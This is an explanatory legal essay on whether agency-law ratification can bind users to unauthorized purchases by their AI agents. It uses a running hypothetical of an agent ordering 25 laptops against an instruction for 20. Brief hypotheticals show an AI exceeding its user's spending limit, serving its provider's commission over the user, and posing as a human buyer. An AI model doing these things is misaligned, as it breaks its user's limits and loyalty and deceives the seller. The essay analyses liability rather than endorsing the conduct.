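# Ratification in agency law as a way to bind users to their AI agents' acts

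## What ratification is and what it requires

Ratification is a rule of agency law, the branch of the common law that determines when one person's acts bind another. It lets a person later adopt an act that someone else did for them without authority, and the act then counts as if the person had authorized it from the start. Courts have long applied the rule to brokers, company officers and relatives who signed things they had no power to sign. Several writers, including Samir Chopra and Laurence White, have proposed extending it to AI agents, software that chooses and carries out actions for a user. If an agent made a purchase that its user had not planned, the user's later approval would make the purchase binding.

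How well that would work depends on what the rule demands, and the demands are easiest to see with a human agent.

### Principals, agents and authority

Agency law involves three parties. The agent acts for the principal and can change the principal's legal position. The third party is whoever deals with the agent. Kleinberger (2011) writes that the agent is often the principal's "interface" with other people.

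Suppose the owner of a small business tells an assistant to buy 20 laptops for at most $16,000, and the assistant orders 25 for $20,000. The price is $800 a laptop either way, but the owner didn't ask for the extra five, and the seller expects $4,000 more than the owner agreed to spend. Does the owner have to pay?

A court would look first for actual authority, which is power to bind the principal that rests on what the principal told or showed the agent. It covers both the task and the steps needed to do it. For example, Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) says that an agent who drives a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf. But a bike shop assistant who gets five dollars to fetch a coffee and buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the shop's account probably had no actual authority to do so. The laptop order is an even easier case, because no reasonable assistant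 reads "20" as 25 or "at most $16,000" as $20,000.

The seller might instead rely on apparent authority, which depends on what the principal led the third party reasonably to believe. If the owner had written to the seller that the assistant handles all equipment purchases, without mentioning a limit, the seller could probably hold the owner to the whole order. The assistant's own claims of authority do not help the seller. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires the seller's belief to be "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the principal's own words or conduct.

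In a 2009 Nebraska case, reprinted by Open Casebook, neither test was met. Frank Koricic signed the papers when his elderly mother entered a nursing home, including an optional agreement to arbitrate disputes. The state's supreme court held that he had actual authority to sign the papers required for admission, but not the optional agreement. He also lacked apparent authority, because his mother had done nothing to suggest that he could sign away her access to the courts. The court added that there was no evidence that she later ratified the agreement.

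If the laptop seller never heard from the owner and simply took the assistant's order, both kinds of authority are missing. (This sets aside estoppel, which holds people liable when they carelessly let others rely on a false impression of authority.) *Ratification and Undisclosed Principals* (Rochvarg, 1989) explains that the principal is then not bound by the contract and cannot enforce it, so the owner does not owe the seller $20,000 and has no claim to the laptops.

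Ratification binds both the owner and the seller. If the owner looks at the order, expects the business to be hiring soon anyway, and tells the assistant to let it stand, the owner then owes $20,000 and the seller owes 25 laptops, on the terms the assistant agreed to.

### The definition and where it came from

The standard American definition is in §4.01(1) of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. In a Restatement, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, tries to summarise the case law in a field as numbered rules. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) completely replaced the second version, from 1958. No legislature enacts these rules, and a court can reject any of them, but judges cite them often and sometimes adopt them outright. According to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, for example,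 a federal appeals court applied the Third Restatement as the federal common law of agency in a dispute over unlawful marketing text messages.

Section 4.01(1) defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act the same effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. "Affirmance" here means that the principal chooses to treat the act as their own.

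Older definitions were narrower. Nineteenth-century English judges allowed ratification only of acts done openly on someone else's behalf, and *Wilson v Tumman* (1843) became a standard authority for that limit. An old treatise, Chest of Books' *Parties To Contracts Insane Persons Corporations Public Companies Part 22*, cites the case for the proposition that there is strictly nothing to ratify if the actor did not profess to be an agent. The House of Lords enforced the limit in 1901, in a case that Rochvarg recounts and that looks much like the laptop order. An agent told to buy wheat at a set price paid more and signed in his own name. His principal approved the deal, then backed out when the price of wheat fell. The seller sued the principal and lost because the agent had never said he was acting for someone else.

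The same idea survived in §82 of the Restatement (Second), which is quoted in the commentary to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* and covered an act "done or professedly done" on the ratifier's account. Section 4.01(1) of the newer Restatement omits that phrase, and under §4.03 even an undisclosed principal, whose existence the third party does not know of, can ratify.

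### How a principal ratifies

Under section 4.01(2), a principal can ratify an act by manifesting assent to its legal consequences or by behaving in a way that justifies a reasonable assumption of consent. An owner who emails the assistant "fine, keep the order" has manifested assent. An owner who unpacks all 25 laptops and hands them out to staff has probably ratified by conduct, although much depends on what the owner knew at the time.

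The email does not have to reach the seller. In her 2009 paper *Ratification*, Deborah DeMott, a Duke law professor who was the Reporter (main drafter) for the Third Restatement, compares the rules of several countries. She finds that in the United States, England and France a ratification can take effect even if the principal has told neither the agent nor the third party. German and South African law require the principal to tell one of them, and Dutch law requires the principal to tell the third party.

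Section 4.01(3) then sets four conditions:

- The act must be one that a principal can ratify, which under §4.03 depends on who did it and for whom.
- The person ratifying must have legal capacity (§4.04).
- The ratification must come in time, before events make it unfair to the third party (§4.05).
- The ratification must cover the whole act (§4.07), so the owner cannot keep 20 laptops and disown the other five.

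Section 4.06 protects a principal who ratified without knowing the material facts, meaning those about the original act that would bear on the decision to ratify.

Legal systems disagree about when the principal must have capacity. Under §4.04 of the Third Restatement, a principal must have existed when the agent acted, but needs capacity only when ratifying. If someone buys a car on behalf of a 17-year-old cousin, the cousin can ratify the purchase on coming of age. English and Scots law also require capacity at the time of the original act, as the Second Restatement did, but the Third Restatement's drafters found little support for that in modern cases. DeMott suspects that the stricter rule grew out of company law, where promoters sign contracts for companies that do not yet exist and some courts refuse to let the company adopt them afterwards. The stricter rule is harder to defend for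 individuals, because the third party made a commitment at the outset and it is not obvious why the principal's youth at the time should release the third party from it.

### Retroactive effect

Under §4.02, ratification creates the effects of actual authority as of the date of the original act. If the assistant ordered the laptops on March 1 and the owner approves on March 20, the contract dates from March 1, and a 30-day delivery period runs from that date.

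Ratification also affects the relationship between principal and agent. An assistant who goes beyond instructions has breached a duty to the owner, who can claim for any loss. Ratification normally ends that claim. Chief Justice Wright's 1972 opinion in *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues*, a California case about a forged signature, shows how completely it can do so. William Rakestraw signed his wife Joyce's name to a $75,000 promissory note, secured on her property, to finance a supermarket. There was evidence that his friend Sherwood Rodrigues had told the notary that he saw her sign. Joyce learned of the forgeries within days, took an interest in the business, and objected only three years later, after the store had failed and the lender had filed a complaint against her. A jury awarded her $30,000. The court reversed the award against Rodrigues because, by adopting the loan, she had released him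 from liability for his part in it.

Section 4.02 has three exceptions to retroactive effect. One prevents a person who procures a ratification by misrepresentation, or by other conduct that would make a contract voidable, from relying on it. Another protects rights that outsiders acquire in the subject matter of the transaction before ratification. If the seller pledges the 25 laptops to a bank on Tuesday and the owner ratifies Monday's order on Wednesday, the bank keeps its security interest. The California Civil Code's *Section 2313* is broader on its face, barring anyone from retroactively validating an unauthorized act to the detriment of third persons without their consent.

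The remaining exception concerns a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss, and it comes from a California case. The directors of the Pacific Vinegar and Pickle Works allowed its president, Sidney Smith, to give one customer about $15,000 of credit. Smith let the customer's notes reach $60,000, hid this from the directors, and charged the customer commissions for renewing the debt. Then the customer went bankrupt. The company claimed on the notes in the bankruptcy, recovered part of the money, and sued Smith's estate for the balance. The estate argued that the company had ratified Smith's acts by claiming on the notes.

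Justice Henshaw (1907), in *Pac. Vinegar & Pickle Works v. Smith*, rejected the argument with a simpler example. An agent who is told to sell wheat for at least a dollar a bushel, but who appears to buyers to have full authority, sells it for fifty cents. The principal cannot undo the sale, and should not lose the claim against the agent for the remaining fifty cents a bushel by accepting the buyer's money.

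DeMott quotes a Restatement illustration based on this case. An agent without actual or apparent authority lends the principal's money to a borrower who becomes insolvent, and the principal files a claim in the bankruptcy. Filing the claim does not release the agent. In the original case, however, Smith had apparent authority, so his company was bound by the sales. Henshaw relied on that fact, because an agent is released only if the principal, knowing everything, still had the power to rescind. Since the agent in the illustration had no authority, the Restatement's exception seems wider than the decision behind it, and protects a principal who could in theory disown the deal but would only lose more by doing nothing. If the assistant had paid the $20,000 in advance and the laptop seller had then become insolvent, the owner could claim in the seller's bankruptcy and still pursue the assistant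 for the shortfall.

### Consent and fairness

DeMott explains these rules as a compromise between two principles. The first is consent. Ratification binds principals because they agree to it, much as they do when they authorize an agent in advance. But consent after the fact has to be more exact. An owner who tells an assistant beforehand to "buy whatever the office needs" validly authorizes purchases the owner never hears about. To ratify a purchase, the owner must know the material facts and assent to that particular act.

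DeMott's example is a Colorado case from 2008, *Siener v. Zeff*. A lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without authority and stole the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from the state bar's fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer that had paid the settlement argued that the client had ratified it by keeping the fund's money. The court declined to find ratification without further investigation of the facts, because nothing the client signed had indicated that taking the fund's money would ratify the settlement.

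The second principle is fairness to the third party. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, which the principal can exercise after seeing how the market has moved. If the price of the laptops falls to $700 while the owner is deciding, the owner can drop the $20,000 order and buy 25 elsewhere for $17,500. If the price rises to $900, buying elsewhere would cost $22,500, so the owner will ratify. The seller loses out in both cases, and may have turned away other buyers in the belief that the laptops were sold.

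If ratification required only consent, the owner could take as long as they liked and adopt only the parts of the deal they wanted. The conditions on timing and on adopting the whole act prevent this, while the conditions on capacity and knowledge ensure that the consent is real. DeMott does not think the two principles fit together neatly, and the differences between countries suggest that no single balance between them is obvious.

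The role of ratification in agency law also varies. In the United States, it arguably matters more for torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud, than for contracts. An early example is Justice Holmes's opinion in *Dempsey v. Chambers*, an 1891 Massachusetts case. A man who was not the defendant's employee delivered coal that the plaintiff had ordered from the defendant, and carelessly broke a plate-glass window. The defendant ratified the delivery. According to LexPlug's brief of the case, the court conceded that people drafting a new legal code might hesitate to impose liability this way, but it considered itself bound by a doctrine with Roman roots and held the defendant liable for the window. Modern plaintiffs use ratification the same way against employers, sometimes to obtain punitive damages.

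Courts often resolve contract disputes through apparent authority rather than ratification. In English law only the third party can rely on apparent authority, so a principal who wants to enforce an unauthorized contract has to ratify it. Under the American Restatements the principal can rely on apparent authority too, although DeMott notes that very few reported cases involve a principal doing so. Ratification therefore has a smaller role in American contract law. It matters mostly where the principal gave the third party no reason to believe the agent had authority, as with the laptop seller who had never heard from the owner.

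## Whether a program's act can be ratified

Suppose the owner gives the same instruction (20 laptops, at most $16,000) to an AI agent instead of a human assistant. The agent has access to the business's account at an online shop and orders 25 laptops for $20,000. A court would first have to decide whether the order needs ratifying at all. Some laws contain an attribution rule, which treats whatever a program does as the act of the person using it. Under such a rule, the owner already owes the $20,000 without ratifying the order. If the law instead treats the program like a human agent, the program exceeded its authority, and the order binds nobody until the owner ratifies it, unless the seller can show apparent authority.

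### Attribution rules

American lawyers would look first at the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted. Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person "if it was the act of the person". According to the official comment, a person's acts include the acts of their human agents and of an "electronic agent", meaning a program that can act without anyone reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or saw the terms.

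Neither section depends on whether the program had authority. In another comment, which Seng and Tan (2021) quote with approval in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, the drafters explain that whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". The Third Restatement's comments also treat programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in unexpected ways. In one of its illustrations, an owner who trains a dog to fetch beer from a local shop, with payment to follow, has to pay for the beer even when the dog goes on its own initiative.

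UETA's reach is less clear when a program does something its user ruled out. The comment to section 9 gives the example of a computer programmed to order goods when it receives inventory information "within particular parameters", and a matching example of an employee who acts "pursuant to authority". No example covers a program that breaks a limit its user set. It is also hard to say what the parameters of a language model's programming are, or whether an instruction typed in plain English is one of them. Under section 9, the legal effect of an attributed record depends on the context and other law, so the user could still argue mistake, and section 10 has a separate rule for some errors. The drafters foresaw programs that would "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adjust the definition of "electronic agent" if such programs appeared.

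A court applying UETA would probably still hold the owner to the laptop order, because the owner chose the program and gave it access to the account, and an order for 25 laptops would not seem odd to the seller. But the law is not settled. Anthony Bellia, a law professor, wrote in 2001 that the new statutes had "not resolved the difficult enforceability questions". Scholz (2018), who quotes him, found that courts and legislatures had since come no closer to an answer.

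### Kerr's case for limits

Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in a Material World*, criticized attribution rules while legislators were still drafting them, but he accepted the reasoning behind them. People who sign a contract without reading it are normally bound because others rely on the signature, and people who run a program that induces others to rely on its orders are in much the same position. They are also best placed to program it properly and monitor it.

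Kerr objected to attributing a program's acts to its user without any limit. He imagined a "super-agent" that runs a factory's purchasing and has to keep production going, save warehouse space and favour certain suppliers. Sooner or later, these priorities will combine to produce a contract that is perfectly logical but that the user never wanted. A third party might accept its terms knowing that the user would never have agreed to them. Kerr argued that the user would then lose the relief that contract law gives for mistakes, because the law would treat the user as having made the offer personally.

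He seems to have overstated this. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, a Singapore case that Seng and Tan discuss, a website automatically accepted orders for laser printers priced far too low. The court held that the website had made contracts on the seller's behalf, but released the seller because of the mistake. But a person had caused that error, whereas Kerr worried about programs that work as designed and choose badly. Courts also don't always grant relief. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal let a trader keep cryptocurrency that its software had bought at erroneous exchange rates, with one judge dissenting on mistake.

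Kerr's solution was to borrow from agency law. Lawyers sometimes divide it into an internal side, the duties that agent and principal owe each other, and an external side, the agent's power to change the principal's legal position towards third parties. Software has no duties, so Kerr used only the external side, which depends only on what the principal did. An agent need not have the capacity to contract, and in unusual cases need not know of its authority. A program could therefore have actual or apparent authority, and any orders it placed outside that authority would not bind the user.

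Ratification would let a user adopt an order that their program placed without authority, if they like the result. Kerr saw no unfairness in this, because the third party had always meant to deal with the person for whom the program claimed to act. But he did not think courts could extend ratification to programs on their own, since agency law applies only to legal persons. He wanted a statute that would deem programs to be agents for this purpose. A draft Australian law came close. It would have bound the apparent sender of a message only if they sent it or someone sent it with their authority, but Kerr could not tell whether its drafters had programs in mind.

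He assumed that instructions to these devices would never be ambiguous because people program them. Users now instruct AI agents in ordinary language, and Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points out that an agent can overstep by filling gaps in its instructions. The owner's "at most $16,000" is clear, but with "get us some decent laptops", a court would have to decide the scope of the agent's implied authority, just as it would with a human assistant.

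Ratification is also in tension with a warning that Kerr himself gave. He wrote that under Roman law, a slave's contract bound the third party, but bound the master only if the master had authorized it in advance. A cunning master could send a slave out to make deals without authority and enforce only the good ones. An owner who gives an AI agent a very low spending limit and then ratifies selectively would be doing something similar. Apparent authority and the limits on when a principal can ratify protect the third party better than Roman law did, but Kerr did not work out whether they are enough when a program can place thousands of orders.

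### Undisclosed principals and undisclosed bots

Kerr hoped that ratification would also encourage users to make it conspicuous that the other side was dealing with a program. Under the older rule he relied on, an undisclosed principal cannot ratify, so users who wanted to keep the right to adopt unauthorized deals would have a reason to disclose. This would reduce misunderstandings, because people who know they are ordering from a machine are less likely to try to haggle with it.

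The rule that an undisclosed principal cannot ratify no longer gives users in the United States a reason to disclose that their agents are programs, because §4.03 of the Third Restatement dropped it. English law still follows the rule, set in the 1901 wheat case Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant, but the incentive looks weak even there, because the rule requires disclosure of the principal, not of the software. An AI agent that emails the seller as "Sam in purchasing" at a named company has disclosed its principal, so the company can ratify even though the agent hid that it is a program. Losing the ability to ratify also matters only if the agent exceeds its authority, the user wants the deal anyway and the seller wants to escape it. Few businesses would redesign their purchasing to avoid that risk. A law requiring bots to identify themselves would be more effective.

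Ratification is more awkward to apply when an agent clicks "buy" in the owner's account without mentioning that an agent is involved. The seller knows about the owner but thinks the owner placed the order, so the order resembles a forged signature more than an ordinary agent's purchase. In *Rakestraw*, the California court let a wife ratify her husband's forgery of her name, so an American owner could probably adopt the order. English courts have traditionally refused to let people ratify forgeries, because a forger does not claim to be acting for anyone else. But an owner who deliberately gave the program the password is hardly the victim of a forgery, and an English court might treat the order as the owner's own.

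### Chopra and White's five solutions

Samir Chopra and Laurence White framed the question as what they called the contracting problem. A contract needs two parties who agree on terms and intend to be legally bound. A program is not a legal person, so the parties must be the buyer and the seller. The problem is to explain how the buyer can have agreed to the terms without knowing what the program agreed to.

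Not everyone thinks that this is a real problem. Mik (2025), in *Artificial intention, unintended contracts*, complains that legal scholars revive it every couple of years, along with headlines about artificial general intelligence. In 2004 Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, set out five ways to solve it, and compared who would bear the loss if the program behaved erratically. (They call the person using the program its operator.)

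| Solution | When the user is bound | Who bears the loss from erratic behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The program is a mere tool | Always | The user, who may be able to recover from the designer |
| The user makes a standing offer to the world to honour the program's contracts | When the third party can reasonably believe that the user would agree | Generally the third party, if that belief would be unreasonable |
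| Courts judge the user's intention by outward appearances | When the third party can reasonably believe that the user agrees | Generally the third party, if that belief would be unreasonable |
| The program is a legal agent but not a legal person | Within the program's actual or apparent authority | The third party, who may have a claim against the designer |
| The program is a legal person | Within the program's actual or apparent authority | The third party, who can sue the program |

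The choice of solution affects whether the owner must pay for the laptops. If the program is a tool, the owner owes $20,000. The owner probably owes it under the next two solutions as well, since an order for 25 laptops looks sensible to a seller who does not know about the limit of 20. An order for 25,000 would be different. The owner's private limit and ratification make much difference only if the program is an agent, with or without legal personality.

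Chopra and White also distinguish autonomy from unpredictability. Other writers had argued that users do not assent to contracts that a program makes autonomously, because they do not know about them. Chopra and White reply that a good employee also makes decisions without consulting the boss, yet stays within well-defined boundaries. In their view, theories based on offers or apparent intention fail only when a program is erratic, not whenever it acts alone. It can be hard to tell whether a program is erratic. The laptop agent broke a clear instruction, which is erratic from the owner's side, but the seller saw nothing unusual.

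They favour agency over personhood, at least for contracts. Personhood would let the third party sue the program for exceeding its authority, but they consider this a small advantage because people seldom rely on such claims. It would also be hard to say which program is the person when many copies work together. A public register of programs might help, but could cost more than it is worth.

Chopra and White answer several objections that apply even to an agent without legal personality. They cite Roman slaves, who made contracts for their masters without being legal persons, against the claim that only persons can consent. They answer the claim that programs lack the intellect to exchange promises by pointing out that a shopping website does everything a telephone sales clerk does, and more reliably. If the site sends the right confirmation and updates the right database, courts can treat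 it as having whatever intention the law requires. Some legal systems require a contract between principal and agent, which a program cannot make, but English and American law do not.

They concede more on mental capacity. The law requires a human agent to be of sound mind and understand the nature of the act, and they accept that it would have to adapt this requirement for programs without human-like intelligence. They also expect the tool approach to survive for some time "on grounds of convenience and justice".

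Their 2004 discussion of contracts covers authority but does not mention ratification, so extending it to ratification is an inference, though an easy one. If courts treat programs "literally" as legal agents, as the fourth solution proposes, it would be odd to apply the rules that let users disown unauthorized contracts but not the rule that lets users ratify them.

In 2011 Chopra and White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* developed the idea of a program with authority but no personality. Seng and Tan recount one of its examples, in which eBay's software bids for a shopper. The shopper bears the loss if they enter the wrong maximum. If the software malfunctions or makes a contract the shopper did not authorize, the shopper or the other trader bears the loss at first, but can then recover it from eBay because eBay has the most control. Many AI agents likewise run on a provider's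 servers, so a user who disowns the laptops, or is stuck with them, may really have a dispute with the provider.

### Whether software can be an agent at all

The Restatement weighs against ratifying a program's act because it requires both principal and agent to be persons. The comment to §1.04(5) excludes inanimate objects and nonhuman animals. Under another comment, a child who shops online with a parent's permission can bind the parent, but the computer is not an agent "because it is not a person". LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* notes that the Indian Contract Act also defines an agent as a person.

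Section 4.03 is a serious obstacle to ratifying a program's act, because it allows a person to ratify only if the actor "acted or purported to act as an agent" on that person's behalf. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (2018), the Ninth Circuit case about marketing texts, lenders had accepted customers through a chain of marketing firms, one of which had sent unlawful messages. The court held that the lenders had not ratified the messages by accepting the customers, because the sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be. A seller or user who wants to avoid the laptop order could argue that a program, too, is not an agent and does not claim to be one.

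The analogy is weak because the sender in *Kristensen* worked for someone else in the chain, whereas the purchasing agent works for the owner, on the owner's instructions, and the order may well state this. The purchasing agent at least *purports* to act for the owner. It is an open question whether something that cannot be an agent can purport to be one, and the Restatement's drafters had no reason to consider it in 2006. Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, concludes from fifteen Supreme Court cases that ratification is a branch of agency law and that courts should look for assent by the agent or purported agent, not by the principal personally. On that account, whether a program's act can be ratified depends largely on whether the program's outward signs of assent are enough, as Chopra and White think they are.

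If ratification is unavailable, the owner's approval might still create a new contract under ordinary contract law. But the new contract would date from the approval, not from the original order, and the seller would have to agree to it. If laptop prices had risen in the meantime, the seller could refuse.

One way around the objection is to give the program a legal person to act through. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* considers both direct recognition of personhood and an indirect route through "algorithmic entities", which are companies that software controls. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that American company law already allows something close to this, because the founders of a limited liability company can put software in charge of it and then leave. The company could be an agent, and a user could ratify its unauthorized acts in the normal way, but setting one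 up seems like a lot of trouble for a purchase of a few laptops.

Seng and Tan think this effort is misplaced because the tool approach already gives the right answers, and courts have applied it for decades to vending machines, car park ticket machines and websites. Some earlier cases about coin-operated lockers and bank night safes seemed to conflict with this approach, and Chopra and White cited them as evidence of inconsistency. Seng and Tan conclude that the courts decided those cases based on who controlled the contents or what kind of transaction it was, not on whether a machine can consent. They add that a human agent who exceeds their authority is answerable to the third party, but software cannot be.

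Part of their 2021 argument, that programs have no true autonomy and cannot handle a wide variety of tasks, has dated. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes systems that plan and carry out complex tasks across the internet with little human involvement. But the legal part of the 2021 argument does not depend on how capable a program is, because a program cannot be an agent under the present definition until the law recognizes it as a person.

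Seng and Tan are less convincing on whether the tool approach gives the right answers. Under that approach the user's instructions make no difference, so an owner who carefully limited the agent to $16,000 is in the same position as one who set no limit. Seng and Tan warn that asking whether the agent had authority would require courts to understand the algorithm. That may have been true of trading software, but in the laptop case a judge need only compare the instruction with the order.

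### Constructive agents and current views

Scholz proposes a compromise in which courts should treat programs as "constructive agents", applying agency law to the companies that use them without pretending that the programs are persons. The proposal concerns black-box algorithms, whose choices their users can't predict or explain. Scholz expects ratification to be a main way of authorizing them, because a company cannot approve in advance, with enough precision, every decision they might make. To enforce a contract, the company would need objective evidence that it knew what the program had done and chose to be bound.

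Scholz suggests three ways to supply that evidence. A company could run a second program that reports in real time on what the first is doing and why, buy insurance against surprises, or have a human approve each transaction. Reports give the company knowledge but don't show that it assented, and insurance suggests only that it expected something to go wrong. Only human approval clearly shows assent to a particular contract, but if the human approves before the order goes out, the approval is ordinary authorization, not ratification.

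Scholz's main example fits even less well. The DAO was an investment fund that ran on code, and in 2016 a hacker used a flaw in the code to take much of its money. Scholz argues that the code was the investors' agent, so the hacker should keep the money. Perhaps the investors had authorized whatever the code allowed, but they did not ratify the theft.

More recent writers tend instead to use agency law to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. Kolt draws on both agency law and the economics of principals and agents to identify problems including hidden information and disloyalty. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also ask how computer science can solve the problems they find. For instance, a user would never need to ratify an overspend by a purchasing agent that cannot exceed its budget. Neither project depends on a court accepting that software is a legal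 agent.

This work also brings back the internal side of agency law that Kerr set aside. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the more expensive one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Lee, in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent while it appears to act for the user, and argues that agency law must be reworked to deal with them. If the laptop agent bought five extra machines because its provider earns a commission on each, the owner could approve the order without learning why the agent placed it.

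## Whether the user has ratified

An owner who approves the extra laptops without hearing about the provider's commission may not know enough for the approval to count as ratification. We assume from here on that users can ratify what their programs do. A court then has to decide what the owner knew about the order, what they did next, and whether that conduct showed consent.

Courts have given little guidance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a law firm's guide to payments by AI agents, reports that no court had yet applied the common law of agency to an autonomous AI system by October 2025. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (July 2026) still treated it as an open question whether courts could adapt existing doctrines to purchases by AI agents one case at a time. David Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* recounts a Canadian decision that comes fairly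 close. Air Canada had to pay a refund that its customer-service chatbot had promised, against the airline's published policy, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the decision rests on attribution rather than ratification. The rules below therefore come from cases about human agents, and applying them to software involves some guesswork.

### What the user has to know

Under §4.06 of the Third Restatement, a ratification does not bind a person who did not know the material facts and did not realize that they didn't know them. The party relying on the ratification, usually the seller in the laptop case, has to prove that the person knew the facts.

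The material facts about the laptop order are mainly the quantity and the price. The owner knows what limits they set, so if they read "25 laptops, $20,000" in an alert, they know that the agent exceeded those limits. The commission is probably material too. It doesn't change what the owner gets or pays, but an owner who knew that the provider profited from the extra five laptops might well have refused them.

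If so, the owner may be able to withdraw the approval. *Ca. Civ. Code § 2314* lets people rescind a ratification made with "an imperfect knowledge of the material facts". According to an older treatise, Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, the principal can escape at least from those who have not acted on the ratification in good faith. A seller who knew nothing about the commission and shipped the laptops because of the owner's approval would therefore have a good case for holding the owner to it.

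Section 4.06 protects people who think they know what they are approving, but someone who knows that they don't and approves anyway takes the risk. If the alert reads only "Your agent has exceeded its limits. View details?" and the owner replies "fine" without looking, the owner can't object later that the total was $20,000.

A principal will rarely admit to having ignored a warning, so courts can infer it. Under a comment to §4.06, which the Colorado Court of Appeals quotes in *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), a court may find that the principal chose to ratify without full knowledge if they were aware of facts "that would have led a reasonable person to investigate further". A principal who ignored an obvious warning will therefore have trouble convincing a court that they had no idea, though not every careless principal ratifies.

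The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction is stricter. It requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve, by someone with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". On a literal reading, the owner who replied "fine" without opening the alert did not ratify, because they made a conscious decision without the required knowledge.

That is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019). Debt collectors had allegedly broken the federal law on telephone marketing and automated calls, and the question was whether the student loan company had ratified their calling practices. In the passage JD Supra quotes, the court held that a jury could find ratification if the company stayed silent and kept accepting the benefits while it knew what the collectors were doing, or knew facts that would have made a reasonable person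 investigate. Judge Bybee dissented and, according to Proskauer's *A Radical Change to Ratification*, thought the majority had come close to imposing strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

The instruction's current text dates from March 2025, almost six years after *Henderson*, and still has no exception for a principal who should have investigated. Model instructions do not bind judges, so a seller's lawyer would ask the judge to add that exception. State law would normally govern a dispute over laptops anyway, and many state courts follow the Restatement. The owner who ignores a clear warning is therefore in a weaker position than the instruction suggests.

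### Approval, use and silence

Express approval is the easy case. If the owner reads the quantity and price in the alert and clicks "approve", they have ratified the order even under the Ninth Circuit's instruction (leaving aside the commission). DeMott explains that approval after the fact has to be specific. Saying "I'm happy with whatever the agent has been doing" would therefore probably not ratify an order the owner had never heard of.

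Now suppose the owner never opens the alert but hands out all 25 laptops to staff when they arrive. Using goods is good evidence of consent, because people don't normally use things they don't intend to pay for, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the user knew at the time. In *Martin v. Hickman*, decided by the Arkansas Supreme Court in 1897, a principal received and then sold property that his agent had bought for him. He learned that the agent had exceeded his authority only after the sale, when he could no longer give the property back. The court held that he had not ratified the purchase.

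The laptop owner has a weaker defence than that, because someone who unpacks 25 boxes after asking for 20 has a reason to open the alert or look at the invoice. A court would probably hold the owner to the whole order. The result could be different if the agent had bought 20 laptops for $1,000 each. The total would still be $20,000, but the owner could not tell from the boxes that the agent had overspent. Using the laptops for a week before seeing the bill would not ratify the price, but continuing to use them afterwards probably would.

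*Siener v. Zeff* illustrates why accepting a benefit need not amount to consent. After George Siener's lawyer stole the proceeds of an unauthorized settlement, Siener took $25,000 from a state fund. The Colorado Court of Appeals had mixed evidence about what he meant by taking it. He had told the insurer that the settlement was unauthorized, and had written in his application to the fund that he never agreed to the amount. But when the money came, he acknowledged it as full reimbursement and kept it. He said he had thought of it as a penalty on the lawyer, unrelated to his injuries.

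The defendants argued that Siener had ratified the settlement by taking the money, by basing his claim to the fund on the settlement, and by failing to reject it. The court accepted that a principal can ratify in any of these ways, but held that the principal must also understand the consequences. There was no clear evidence that Siener knew taking the money could mean accepting the settlement, or knew he could have rejected it if he had acted in time. He did not have a lawyer when he applied to the fund. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether he had ratified. If he hadn't, he could pursue his injury claim, but only after putting the $25,000 in escrow, so that he would not be paid twice for the same loss.

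This could matter a lot for AI agents. Many users who discover an overspend will assume that they have to accept it, and under an attribution rule they would be right. But if the law gives them a choice, a user who keeps the laptops only because they think they must has not made that choice, and may not have ratified under the Colorado court's reasoning. The court was generous, since §4.06 is about the facts of the original act and courts usually expect people to know the law. Courts would probably be less generous to a business with its own lawyers than to a man whose lawyer had just stolen from him.

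Silence is weaker evidence of ratification than use. If the owner reads the alert and does nothing, DeMott thinks they have not consented, even if they know every material fact. Silence counts as consent when the owner has reason to know that the seller will take it as approval, often because of their past dealings. For instance, if the agent went over its limit on four earlier orders from the same seller and the owner paid for each without comment, the seller could reasonably take silence about a fifth as approval. The pattern might also show that the agent had authority for the fifth order from the start.

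The Colorado court was stricter with silent principals. It wrote that a client who discovers an unauthorized settlement must either reject it in time or ratify it, because the other side is entitled to think the case is over. South African law is at the other extreme. DeMott reports that it recognizes ratification only if there is no other reasonable interpretation of the principal's conduct. The risk that an owner ratifies an order by leaving the seller waiting for a month therefore depends on the jurisdiction. If the alert went to a spam folder and the laptops have not arrived, the owner has not ratified the order under any of these views, because the owner does not know there is an order to reject.

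Returning five laptops can be evidence for or against ratification, depending on what the owner tells the seller. "We asked for 20, so please take these back" is an objection to the order. (The owner still may not be able to keep the other 20, because a principal cannot ratify part of a transaction.) But "we'd like to return five under your 30-day policy" relies on a term of the contract, and an owner who writes that, knowing what the agent ordered, has probably ratified the purchase of all 25.

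### The weekend with 12,000 orders

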